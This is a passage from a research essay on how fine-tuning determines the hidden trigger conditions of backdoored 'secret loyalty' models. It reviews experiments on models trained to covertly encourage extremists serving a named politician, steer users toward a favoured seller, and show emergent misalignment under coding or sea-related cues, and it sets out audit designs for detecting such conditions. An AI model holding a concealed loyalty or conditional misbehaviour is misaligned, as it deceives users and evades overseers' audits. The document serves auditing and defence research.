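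The judge's content safeguards sometimes stopped it from scoring a reply. This happened in 320 of the 34,447 attempts, and 271 still failed after three retries. Of those failures, 225 were in conversations that met the full condition, and they peaked at turns 11 to 15, after the user's escalation had built up. Because one flagged reply is enough for a conversation to count, a missing score matters only if the judge flagged no other reply in that conversation. At worst, the true activation rate would be about 3.5 points higher, which would widen the gaps in the table.

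The refusals are a bigger problem for studying escalation itself. The judge scored each reply separately, so the data could in principle show on which turn each model started to encourage the user and how extreme the user had become by then. But the missing scores are concentrated in the part of the conversation where that question is most interesting.

### Extremists who name nobody

The held-out test seems to have contained only the four sets in the last table. They total 500 conversations per model, and the paper's total of 3,500 matches seven models, which are the three main ones, the one without negatives, and three that Lamerton and Roger trained on a diluted version of the data. The test therefore seems to have left out two other combinations, a calm user who talks about another politician and an extreme user who names no politician.

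The lack of calm conversations about other politicians matters little, since the calculation above works without them. The lack of extreme users who name no politician is a bigger problem. The extreme users in the wrong-principal negatives always supported a rival politician, so a model could have learned to encourage extreme users unless they support someone other than A or oppose A. That rule gives the same results in all four test sets as the intended rule, to encourage extreme users who want to help A. The two rules differ for a user who has become violently angry with a landlord or an employer and never mentions politics. If a model encourages that user, escalation alone is enough to trigger the behaviour, and the names of other politicians only suppress it.

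Some evidence counts against this. The model without negatives had no examples to learn such an exception from, yet, excluding B₁, it encouraged only 12% of the extremists who supported other politicians. In the audits, a tool that was given the situation but not the principal scored the trained models about the same as unmodified ones, which would be surprising if they encouraged extremists in general. But when Lamerton and Roger read the audit transcripts from the 1.5B and 7B models, they found it hard to tell loyalty to A from a general willingness to encourage extremism. The 32B model's activations were more clearly tied to A.

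The total of 3,500 conversations also implies that the untouched Qwen models were not included, so the held-out test cannot show the rise over them that Lamerton and Roger require of a loyalty. This omission is serious for the smallest model. In an audit that used full knowledge of the condition and the principal, the untouched 1.5B model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the trained one. The untouched model may have been willing to help nearly any extremist, in which case the fine-tuning mainly taught it to refuse everyone except A's supporters. The finished model would still have a conjunctive condition, but the training would have narrowed an existing behaviour rather than added a new one. Similarly, in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's patent summaries, most of the gap came from a fall when the name was absent.

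The data give good evidence that, once a user is extreme, the models' behaviour depends heavily on whether the plan favours A, but weaker evidence about which part of the situation the models detect. They are unlikely to be responding to turn number alone, because a model with a trigger like the one Lu and colleagues planted would have responded to long conversations about any politician. But if the extreme conversations were longer than the calm ones, the models could still be responding to the combination of a plan that favours A and many turns. A tester could check this by giving the models calm supporters of A who chat for fifteen turns, and extreme supporters who state their plan in the first message.

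## How training settles which condition is learned

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the replies in its training examples more likely. The loss, the number that training reduces, depends only on how likely the model makes those replies. If every user whom the model encourages in training is both extreme and a supporter of A, a model that reacts to extremity has the same loss as one that reacts to support for A. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't separate them.

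### What 1,000 matching conversations leave open

Suppose a training file contains 1,000 conversations in which an extreme user supports A and the model encourages them. If we consider only whether the user is extreme and whether the politician is A or B, there are four cells. A rule assigns either "encourage" or "behave normally" to each cell, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The 1,000 conversations fix the answer in one cell and leave 8 rules. Adding a million more conversations of the same kind would leave the same 8, because only negative examples can fix the answers in the other cells.

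| Training file | Rules left | Familiar conditions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 extreme supporters of A, encouraged | 8 | situational, named-principal, conjunctive |
| The 1,000, plus 100 extreme supporters of B, refused | 4 | named-principal, conjunctive |
| The 1,000, plus 100 calm supporters of A, answered normally | 4 | situational, conjunctive |
| The 1,000, plus both sets of 100 | 2 | conjunctive |
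| All of these, plus 100 calm supporters of B, answered normally | 1 | conjunctive |

In the fourth row, the other surviving rule is to encourage extreme supporters of A and calm supporters of B. This rule fits all the data, but hardly anyone would expect a model to learn it, so something besides the data must make some rules more likely than others.

The added examples still have a large effect on the loss. The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the reply in the file. Suppose a model gives 99% to whatever reply fits its rule. The 1,000 positives then add 1,000 × −ln 0.99, or about 10, to the loss under every surviving rule. The 100 extreme supporters of B add about 1 under a conjunctive rule, but 100 × −ln 0.01, or about 461, for a model that encourages every extreme user. That model could lower its total to about 335 by giving encouragement a probability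 of only 91%, the share of extreme users in the file who are encouraged, but the total under the conjunctive rule is about 11.

Real conversations differ in far more than two ways. Adding length as a third factor gives eight combinations and 256 possible rules. If every extreme conversation in the training file is long and every calm one is short, 16 rules still fit all four kinds of example, including some that depend on length but not on extremity. Separating the cue, the topic and the beneficiary also requires more examples, such as ones in which the model refuses extreme opponents of A.

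### What chooses when the data do not

A rule with a higher loss can also survive training in practice. BERT, an early language model, was trained to classify whether one sentence implies another. It classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words are the same. Word overlap had given the right answer in 90% of the training examples where it occurred, and BERT relied on it despite the other 10%, even though its internal representations contained good information about who did what to whom. In the toy case with 100 refusals, extremity is about as reliable, predicting encouragement 91% of the time.

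Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to explain such failures with two factors. One is evidence, the share of training examples that are negative examples, in which a misleading feature appears without the feature that determines the answer. The other is extractability, how easily a model can detect a feature given what it learned in pretraining. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. The labels take fewer bits if the classifier becomes accurate quickly, so a low count means that the feature is easy to extract.

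The first experiments trained small networks to classify lists of ten numbers. The misleading feature was always the number 2. Half of the 200,000 original examples contained both the misleading feature and the real one, and the other half contained neither. When the real feature was the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, replacing 0.1% of the examples with counterexamples was enough for the network to learn the right rule. When the real feature was that the first number equals the last, which took over a thousand times as many bits to detect, the network kept failing even with a large share of counterexamples.

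The pattern held for pretrained language models on 20 sets of English sentences, each pairing a rule of grammar with a misleading feature such as sentence length. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the misleading feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract, models tended to learn it even if the two always occurred together. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

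Reinforcement learning produced similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a target feature was present and negative text otherwise. On three tasks of increasing difficulty, the model stopped relying on the misleading feature only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the data, respectively.

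On the hardest of these tasks, a high share of counterexamples also made the model do much worse on prompts that contained both features, possibly because it had learned to act as if the target feature never occurred. In the equivalent case for a loyalty, adding negative examples would make the model more selective but also make it show the loyalty less often when it should. Cruz and colleagues discarded the training runs that failed outright, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over.

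Pretraining also affects which features a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa and found that a preference for linguistic features over surface ones began to appear only after more than a billion words of pretraining. Versions with more pretraining needed fewer clarifying examples, although the preference varied a lot between pairs of features. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. On two language-understanding tasks, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning.

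For the politician case, this suggests that ambiguous data would favour a named-principal disposition, because A's name is a fixed string, while the model has to judge escalation over several turns. But chat models have usually had safety training on dangerous requests, so they may detect extremity almost as easily as a name. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples doesn't resolve this, because its two tests supported opposite conclusions. Researchers could measure how extractable extremity, A's name and benefit to A are in the original Qwen model, use this to predict which condition it will learn, and test the prediction by training on positive examples alone.

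### When benign data create a condition

Developers can supply negative examples without meaning to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code that nobody requested may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers can respond by mixing benign data into the training file, training on benign data afterwards, or changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable.

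These remedies mostly worked on a standard set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. When Dubiński and colleagues added a cue that resembled the training data, the bad behaviour came back at widely varying rates.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | request for a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
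| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | request for a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | request for a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | a stated teaching purpose | near zero | 7.1% |

The first two rows fit the toy case well. The insecure code shows bad behaviour in a coding context, and the benign chats show good behaviour everywhere else. Together they count against "behave badly everywhere" but not against "behave badly when the prompt looks like code". A small amount of benign data was enough. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was still below 0.4% without the cue. With the cue it was 25.0%, barely higher than with 20% insecure code.

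Some sensitivity to context was present even without mixing. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked coding. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces both a general shift in behaviour and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly remove the general shift. This hypothesis would explain why a model could look fully repaired on ordinary questions.

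The insecure code and the benign chats differ in almost every way, so the model could have learned many different cues. For a cleaner test, Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish or seafood. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none when the questions were about a road trip or quick money in general. So training on poisonous fish recipes had led the model to give bad answers of other kinds to questions about the sea. However, these are among three questions the researchers selected to illustrate the effect. A third version of each question, set in mining for instance, would show whether the model responds to the sea or to any unusual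 setting.

The evidence on later benign training is much weaker. A rate of 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400, though the original GPT-4o produced none with the same cue, so the effect may well be real. This remedy left far less bad behaviour than mixing did, but the experiments used different amounts of benign data, so the comparison isn't fair. Dubiński and colleagues describe a more worrying case from 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on Anthropic's training. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

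The teaching result depends on the model. GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 7.1% of answers when the question came with a teaching purpose, but GPT-4o did so in only 0.3%. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain the 7.1%.

### A training prompt that becomes the condition

In inoculation prompting, developers try to use the same mechanism deliberately. When they suspect that some training data show bad behaviour, they add an instruction asking for that behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave that way when the instruction is absent. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, every insecure-code example came with a system prompt telling GPT-4.1 to be malicious. The trained models behaved much better with no system prompt, but they also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one describing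 the model as truth-seeking. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

The identification problem may explain this. Every example of insecure code had the malicious system prompt, and the file had no examples of good behaviour under a different one. The rules "misbehave when told to be malicious" and "misbehave when there is a system prompt of this general kind" therefore had the same loss. Adding secure code under various other system prompts would test this explanation.

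Results were more erratic in a second experiment, which used the Hitler persona from the first section, where biographical answers came with an unusual output format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in that format. Inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the test used the same instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and some models also called themselves Hitler when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Under an instruction to be funny when role-playing, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between models that differed only in their random seed, so chance seems to have settled part of the condition that the data left open. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower condition, and only very similar wording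 triggered the persona.

Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When that prompt was present at test time, 11.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they came from another model. The model trained on its own answers also behaved well under a harmless variant of the prompt and under the opposite prompt, so the condition it learned for misbehaving was narrower.

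Including written reasoning in the training data appeared to help more, but the reasoning text accounts for only about 3 points of the 15-point drop in misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's ordinary answers, and 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning. After training on answers from the same reasoning process with the reasoning removed, the rate was 6.3%. The other 12 points must come from other differences in the answers or their format.

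### A condition learned as suppression

Besides learning when to show a behaviour, a model can learn to show it by default and withhold it in certain cases. *One-Sided Gates*, a 2026 hackathon project on secret loyalties, provides an example, although the evidence comes from unreviewed model cards.

The card for the project's main model, *r2_data* (bookxd, 2026), describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to favour Quillory, a fictional seller of software-monitoring tools. Quillory has five competitors, also fictional, so a model with no preference should choose it one time in six, or 16.7%. The model was meant to favour Quillory only for users in regulated industries. Training covered healthcare, banking, aviation and insurance, and the tests added four others, including pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy. Users outside regulated industries worked in fields such as landscape gardening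 and coffee roasting.

Each test used the same 59 prompts with one detail changed, so the comparison is well matched. A second card, in *r2_rep* (bookxd, 2026), covers a model trained repeatedly on 1,372 conversations instead of on 6,793 different ones, for the same number of steps. The cards give each result as a difference from prompts that mention no industry, and the last two columns below convert these differences to rates.

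| User | Condition learned as a rise | Condition learned as suppression | *r2_data* | *r2_rep* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a regulated industry from training | high | high | 78% | 76% |
| No industry mentioned | low | high | 80% | 59% |
| In an unregulated industry | low | low | 42% | 46% |

*r2_data* recommends Quillory less often only when the user works in an unregulated industry, where recommendations fall by 37 points. That drop is very unlikely to be due to chance across these prompts (p = 0.00003). A tester who compared only the first two rows would miss it and conclude that the model recommends Quillory to everyone equally. Even gardeners and coffee roasters still heard about Quillory more than twice as often as they would from an unbiased model.

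The two rules are another case of the identification problem. If every training conversation that asks for a recommendation mentions an industry, the file doesn't determine what the model should do when no industry is mentioned. A model can treat such a user like a banker or like a gardener at no extra loss. The cards don't include enough detail to confirm that the file had this gap, but the results suggest it did. The difference between regulated and unregulated users is similar in both models, at about 36 and 31 points. The models differ most in where they place a user who mentions no industry. Lamerton and Roger's tests similarly leave out extreme users who name no politician.

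In *r2_rep*, the only significant result was the rise of 17 points for regulated industries from training. It's a shaky result. The p-value was 0.04 in one of seven comparisons, and adding an irrelevant identifier to the prompt, which should do nothing, lowered the rate by 14 points. (A footnote on the card calls this model the one with no loyalty, which contradicts the rest of the card and is probably a copying error.)

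*r2_data* recommended Quillory to users from unseen regulated industries about as often as to users from the training industries. It treated users with no stated industry the same way. The first result could mean that the model learned the class "regulated" rather than four industry names, but a model that could recognise only unregulated businesses, and had learned nothing about regulation, would produce the same figures.

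Even the large drop has two further problems. In a model with no loyalty, a single clause hinting at one seller's advertised strength moved that seller's share by as much as 41.5 points, more than the drop itself. Mentioning a coffee roaster might therefore favour a competitor even without a learned loyalty. *c0_matched* (bookxd, 2026) describes the project's control for this as the reference for every effect in the project's paper, but the 37-point figure on the *r2_data* card compares the *r2_data* model only with itself. Training is also noisy. One of the control's three training runs produced a significant result even though there was no condition to learn. The p-values account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

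Before running the tests, the researchers registered an explanation of what determines whether a model learns a rise or suppression. Their results contradicted it, and they say they don't know how to choose between them. An auditor therefore can't predict from the training data which one a model will learn, and would have to test the model with users inside the class, users outside it, and users who state no industry.

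### Further training on a loyal model

Further training of a finished model organism may also change its condition, its behaviour or both. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for model organisms that vary in both activation breadth and action breadth. An unreviewed forum post from 2026 describes an attempt to widen the behaviour of the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It used a version of Constitutional AI, in which another model criticises or scores replies against written principles, and training then favours the replies that do better. Developers normally use this method to make models safer, but here the principles rewarded a wider variety of ways to help A, while still penalising help for the wrong politician.

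The experiment had two stages, fine-tuning on revised replies and then reinforcement learning. As the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash sorted the model's replies into five kinds of action.

| Measure | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of action types | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Selectivity for the principal | 74.2% | 95.2% | 91.7% |
| Selectivity for the situation | 78.7% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
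| Detected by an auditor who knew the principal | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Detected by an auditor with full knowledge | 17% | 21% | 21% |

Entropy is zero when every reply is of the same kind and rises as replies spread across more kinds. The post doesn't state the unit, so the size of the change is hard to judge. If the unit is bits, five equally common kinds would score 2.32, and a score of 0.81 could come from just two kinds split 75–25. The final model did produce one kind of reply that the starting model never had, in which it attacked an opponent's credibility or supported A's version of events.

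The figures show a wider range of actions but not a wider condition, although the post presents this as making a narrow loyalty more adaptable to the conversation. The condition became tighter on both selectivity measures, with leakage to another politician falling from about 26% to 8% and leakage to harmless conversations about A falling from about 21% to 7%. Every positive example in the training data still met the original condition of an extreme user and the right politician.

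The fine-tuning data included new negative examples of each kind, which may explain some of the improvement in selectivity. The post calls this improvement surprising, since a model with more ways to act might have more ways to misfire, but the toy case suggests that the negative examples should improve selectivity whatever happens to the range of actions. A control model trained on the same negative examples and the original positive ones would separate their effect from that of the wider range of actions. The starting model also had plenty of room to improve. The post says that its baseline figures are higher than Lamerton and Roger's, but their paper reports 99% selectivity for the principal in a model of this size, so the two sets of tests must differ considerably.

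Auditors who did not know the principal detected nothing in any of the three models, so the extra training made no measurable difference to their results. Detection by auditors who did know rose slightly, perhaps because a model's loyalty shows more often when it has more ways to help A. The published examples include prompts that begin the model's answer with a confession of loyalty and ask it to continue. A model without the loyalty training might well continue such a confession too, and the post gives no detection rate for such a model, so even the starting model's 10% may not reflect its loyalty.

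Researchers would need to test situations that the original training never covered to find out whether the condition can widen. For example, a calm campaign worker for A's rival might ask for help checking a budget. If the model started to sabotage that work, it would have learned to recognise a new kind of opportunity to help A.

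## Behavioural tests that separate the two

Training data can be consistent with several possible conditions for a behaviour, and a tester who receives a finished model may never see the data. The tester can still learn a lot by running matched conversations. A harmless target behaviour is easiest to test because safety refusals don't interfere.

Suppose researchers have fine-tuned a shopping assistant, and a tester suspects it pushes hurried buyers towards Norvane, a seller of accounting software. Norvane and its only rival, Tesserlin, are both fictional. The target behaviour is telling the user to commit immediately instead of comparing options. The situation s is 1 if the user has grown urgent over the conversation and 0 if calm. The entity e is the seller the user is considering.

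With a situational trigger, the assistant would rush every urgent user. With a named-principal disposition, it would rush anyone considering Norvane, and with a conjunctive condition, it would rush only urgent users considering Norvane. The original model has no information about either company, so it should treat them alike. A tester could not assume the same about two real politicians.

### Four cells in two models

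The tester writes 200 conversations with a gap for the seller's name and a calm and an urgent version of the user's messages. Each conversation then appears in all four cells, and the tester runs every version on both the suspect model and its base model. These are invented results:

| Model | Urgent, Norvane | Urgent, Tesserlin | Calm, Norvane | Calm, Tesserlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 30% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
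| Base | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

Write p1A for the rate with an urgent user and Norvane, p0B for the rate with a calm user and Tesserlin, and so on. Then

situation effect = ½ [(p1A − p0A) + (p1B − p0B)]

principal effect = ½ [(p1A − p1B) + (p0A − p0B)]

interaction = (p1A − p0A) − (p1B − p0B)

The situation effect is the average change in the rate when the user becomes urgent, and the principal effect is the average change when Norvane replaces Tesserlin. The interaction is the effect of urgency with Norvane minus its effect with Tesserlin. To get the same quantities in log-odds, the tester replaces each rate p with ln(p / (1 − p)).

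| Effect | Suspect, points | Base, points | Difference, points | Suspect, log-odds | Base, log-odds | Difference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 16 | 3 | 13 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Principal | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Interaction | 12 | 0 | 12 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The principal effect rules out a purely situational trigger, which would produce equal rates for the two sellers. The situation effect rules out a pure named-principal disposition only because it is much larger in the suspect model than in the base model.

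Leaving the base model out of a test can reverse the conclusion. In an unreviewed forum experiment from 2026, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time when instructed in the system prompt to be malicious. The original Qwen did so 39.7% of the time under the same prompt. Without that baseline, the fine-tuned model's rate could be mistaken for evidence of hidden misalignment.

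### When the scale changes the verdict

The invented suspect model has an interaction of 12 points, but the interaction is slightly negative in log-odds. Urgency adds 22 points with Norvane and 10 with Tesserlin, but it multiplies the odds by 4.9 with Norvane and by 6.7 with Tesserlin, because the calm rate with Tesserlin was so low. If we treat the 200 conversations in each cell as independent, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 3 to 21 points, or −1.5 to 0.9 in log-odds. A tester using points could therefore correctly report a clear interaction, while one using log-odds could correctly report none.

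Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that an interaction is a departure from effects that add in a linear model of probabilities, and from effects that multiply in a logistic model. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that if two risk factors' effects multiply, their combined effect on risk is also greater than the sum of their separate effects. The reverse doesn't hold, as the invented table shows. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interaction separately for differences in risk, log-risk and log-odds.

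For an audit, percentage points are usually the better choice because they measure how many more users get the bad advice. Logistic regression is the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, so a tester who uses the software's default will often test log-odds without having chosen to. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results and to report all four rates, so that readers can check the result on the other scale.

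Some interactions appear on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. The interaction is not removable if urgency raises the rate with Norvane but lowers it, or has no effect, with Tesserlin. A perfect conjunctive condition would produce no effect with Tesserlin, so the choice of scale matters most for leaky models.

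The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples had a 77% activation rate in the full condition. In percentage points, this is far above the 24% that the separate effects of extremity and A can explain. In log-odds, the sign of the interaction depends on the rate for calm users who discuss other politicians, which nobody measured. If that rate is 1%, the separate effects predict 55% for the full condition, so the interaction is positive. If it is 0.2%, they predict 86%, so the interaction is negative. The sign changes at about 0.37%, and a tester would need roughly 800 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare even once.

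### Changing the escalation one part at a time

"Urgent" in the Norvane test still covers both the user's last message and the history before it. The tester can separate them with another four-cell design, this time with Norvane as the seller throughout. The tester writes calm and urgent versions of both the history and the last message, and uses all four combinations.

| What the model responds to | Calm history, calm ending | Calm history, urgent ending | Urgent history, calm ending | Urgent history, urgent ending |
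|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last message | low | high | low | high |
| Earlier messages | low | low | high | high |
| Both together | low | low | low | high |

A high rate after a calm history shows that the model does not need a build-up, and one after a calm ending shows that it does not respond only to the latest message. The assistant's earlier replies should come from the same script in every version. Scripted replies may not sound like the model being tested, so the main comparison is worth repeating with the model writing its own.

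If the earlier messages affect the model's behaviour, shuffling them shows whether the model adds up signs of urgency or responds to a steady rise in urgency. The messages must make sense in any order, because otherwise a drop in the behaviour after shuffling might only mean that the conversation had become incoherent. For example, "The auditors have moved it to Thursday" can't come before the user has mentioned any auditors.

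As a separate control for length, the tester replaces the urgent history with small talk that has the same number of turns and about the same number of words. If the rate stays high, conversation length could explain the result. The messages must also stay in the chat format, because a planted trigger that counts turns, like the one Lu and colleagues built, can fail when the formatting changes.

It also helps to vary the urgency of the last message in five or six steps, with human raters scoring each version. The tester needs to run each conversation at every step and look at its results separately, because the average across conversations can rise gradually even if the model's behaviour changes abruptly in each one. This can happen when the change comes at step 2 in one conversation and at step 4 in another.

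These tests need repeating with Tesserlin in place of Norvane, and in the base model. If an urgent history raises the rate only when the user is considering Norvane, the behaviour depends on escalation and Norvane together. If it raises the rate with both sellers, the cause is either a situational trigger or ordinary weakening over long conversations, and only a comparison with the base model can distinguish them.

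### Changing who the conversation mentions

Next, the tester keeps the user urgent and changes the reference to Norvane. Each version can refute something different.

| Version of the urgent conversation | Result | Hypothesis it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Describes Norvane without naming it | high | the model needs the name |
| Considers Tesserlin, and mentions living on Norvane Street | low | the name alone is enough |
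| Considers a seller with a newly invented name | high | the model needs Norvane |
| Considers a new seller that closely resembles Norvane | high | the condition covers Norvane alone |
| Considers Tesserlin, the rival | high | the behaviour appears only when it would help Norvane |
| Mentions no seller | high | the model needs any principal at all |

Norvane is an invented company that appears only in the suspect model's fine-tuning data, so a test that describes it without naming it has to use facts from that data. A low rate might only mean that the model didn't recognise the company, so the tester should first check that the model can supply the name when given the description. This is easier with real principals because pretraining data contain plenty about them.

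For some principals, the name and the description can refer to different people. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that a principal may be an individual, an organisation or a role, such as the president of the United States. The tester can distinguish loyalty to the person from loyalty to the role by stating in the prompt that somebody else now holds the office. Behaviour that follows the new holder indicates loyalty to the role, while behaviour that stays with the old one indicates loyalty to the person.

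Tests need more than one substitute of each kind. When Lamerton and Roger audited their main 7B model with full knowledge of the condition, the detection rate was 18% for A and between 4% and 8% for each of four substitutes, which supports a disposition tied to A. But in their model without negative examples, a single politician accounted for nearly half the leakage, so a tester who tried only that politician, or only one of the others, would have badly misjudged how far the behaviour spread.

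The version with no seller is easy to forget, and Lamerton and Roger seem to have left its equivalent out of their held-out test. Without the no-seller version, a model that rushes every urgent user except those who mention Tesserlin would wrongly look conjunctive.

### Reversing who benefits

None of these substitutions shows whether the model acts in Norvane's interest. To test that, the tester keeps the names and varies whether the user is in a hurry to buy from a seller or to cancel a contract with it. The prompt also states that anyone who leaves one seller has to move to the other.

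| What the model responds to | Buy from Norvane | Cancel Norvane | Buy from Tesserlin | Cancel Tesserlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency alone | high | high | high | high |
| Norvane's name, or Norvane as the topic | high | high | low | low |
| Benefit to Norvane | high | low | low | high |

This works because the target behaviour, telling the user to commit at once, makes sense for all four users. If the model tells people to cancel Norvane immediately, it isn't acting in Norvane's interest, however strongly it responds to the name. If it urges them to leave Tesserlin in a conversation that never mentions Norvane, the name can't be the cue. The prompt in that version can't name Norvane, so the model must have learned in training that Norvane is the only alternative for Tesserlin's customers.

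Matching is harder here than in a plain name swap because cancelling is in some ways riskier than buying. A firm could lose its records, so a sensible assistant might advise more caution whoever benefits. Comparing the two sellers controls for this, because a general reluctance to recommend cancelling would lower the second and fourth columns equally, while a preference for Norvane would make them differ.

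A mixed result is quite likely, as with Lamerton and Roger's model without negative examples. In that case, the tester can report two numbers, one for the change of name and one for the reversal, instead of assigning the model to a single row.

### Scoring without deciding the answer

All these comparisons need a single definition of the target behaviour that applies in every cell. "Urges the user to buy from Norvane" is a bad definition because a reply about Tesserlin can't meet it, so the principal would appear to matter whatever the model had learned. The same problem made Lamerton and Roger's judging instructions hard to interpret.

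The scorer should therefore judge whether each reply tells the user to commit on the spot and, separately, who would gain if the user followed the advice. For the first judgement, the tester can replace both sellers' names with neutral labels so that the scorer's opinion of a name can't affect the answer. Even then, the scorer may still recognise real principals from the rest of the passage. For a plain recommendation between invented sellers, a program can search the reply for the name, as bookxd did with Quillory.

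Scoring both sides of the condition requires testing users who clearly fail to meet it as well as users who say nothing relevant. The Norvane test therefore needs a third group, who say they have months to decide. A model may treat users who mention no deadline the same as urgent ones and hold back only with this third group, as happened with the suppression learned in *One-Sided Gates*.

Averages across questions can also hide how a model behaves on individual ones. In the mixtures that Dubiński and colleagues tested, the average rate of misaligned answers under the coding cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares to check whether this was noise, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. A tester should publish the rate for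 each question, or at least check whether one or two questions produce most of the effect.

### How many conversations are enough

Leakage rates are often close to zero, and zero events prove less than they seem to. For no events in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 100 this is 3.84 / 103.84, or about 3.7%. So a model that never misfires in 100 test conversations could still misfire in about one in 27.

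If a behaviour appears in 1% of conversations, the chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For a rate of 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. Each cell needs this many runs, and only conversations that meet the condition being tested count, so calm conversations don't help to test what the model does with urgent users.

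Comparing two cells takes more conversations than estimating the rate in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 430 conversations in each cell. If the rates are similar, detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many conversations per cell, because the estimate combines the noise from four cells instead of two. The total is then about four times as large.

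Matched prompts can reduce the number of conversations needed, because each prompt is run with both names and acts as its own control. McNemar's test, which bookxd used, counts only the prompts whose result changes between the two versions. Suppose 12 prompts change from "no" to "yes" when Norvane replaces Tesserlin, and 2 change from "yes" to "no". If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

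Repeated answers to one question are less informative than answers to different questions. Fifty answers to each of 26 questions make 1,300 answers, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1 (a modest figure chosen for illustration), they provide only as much information about the average rate as roughly 220 independent answers. Conversations with one model, however many, cannot measure the variation between training runs.

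A tester may also want to show that a factor makes no difference, for instance that a condition is purely situational. Failing to find a principal effect doesn't show this, since a small test can easily miss a real effect. The tester has to decide in advance how small a gap would be negligible, then show that the true gap lies within that range. For example, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the effect of a training prompt was the same in two kinds of model to within 3 percentage points. If the rates for Norvane and Tesserlin were both 5%, a tester would need about 900 conversations per cell for an 80% chance of showing that they are equal to within 3 points.

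### A condition that came from a default prompt

An unreviewed project posted on a forum in 2026 shows most of these methods and problems in one small experiment. Its author wanted to rebuild one of Dubiński and colleagues' conditionally misaligned models and, as a control, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 benign chat conversations. The control was misaligned, and more so under some system prompts than others.

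The cause was a default setting in Qwen's software, which inserts a system prompt when a conversation has none. The prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and then describes the model as a helpful assistant. All 10,000 training conversations therefore contained the same identity sentence. The author had also used this default prompt as a neutral baseline in tests, although it was the condition that triggered the behaviour.

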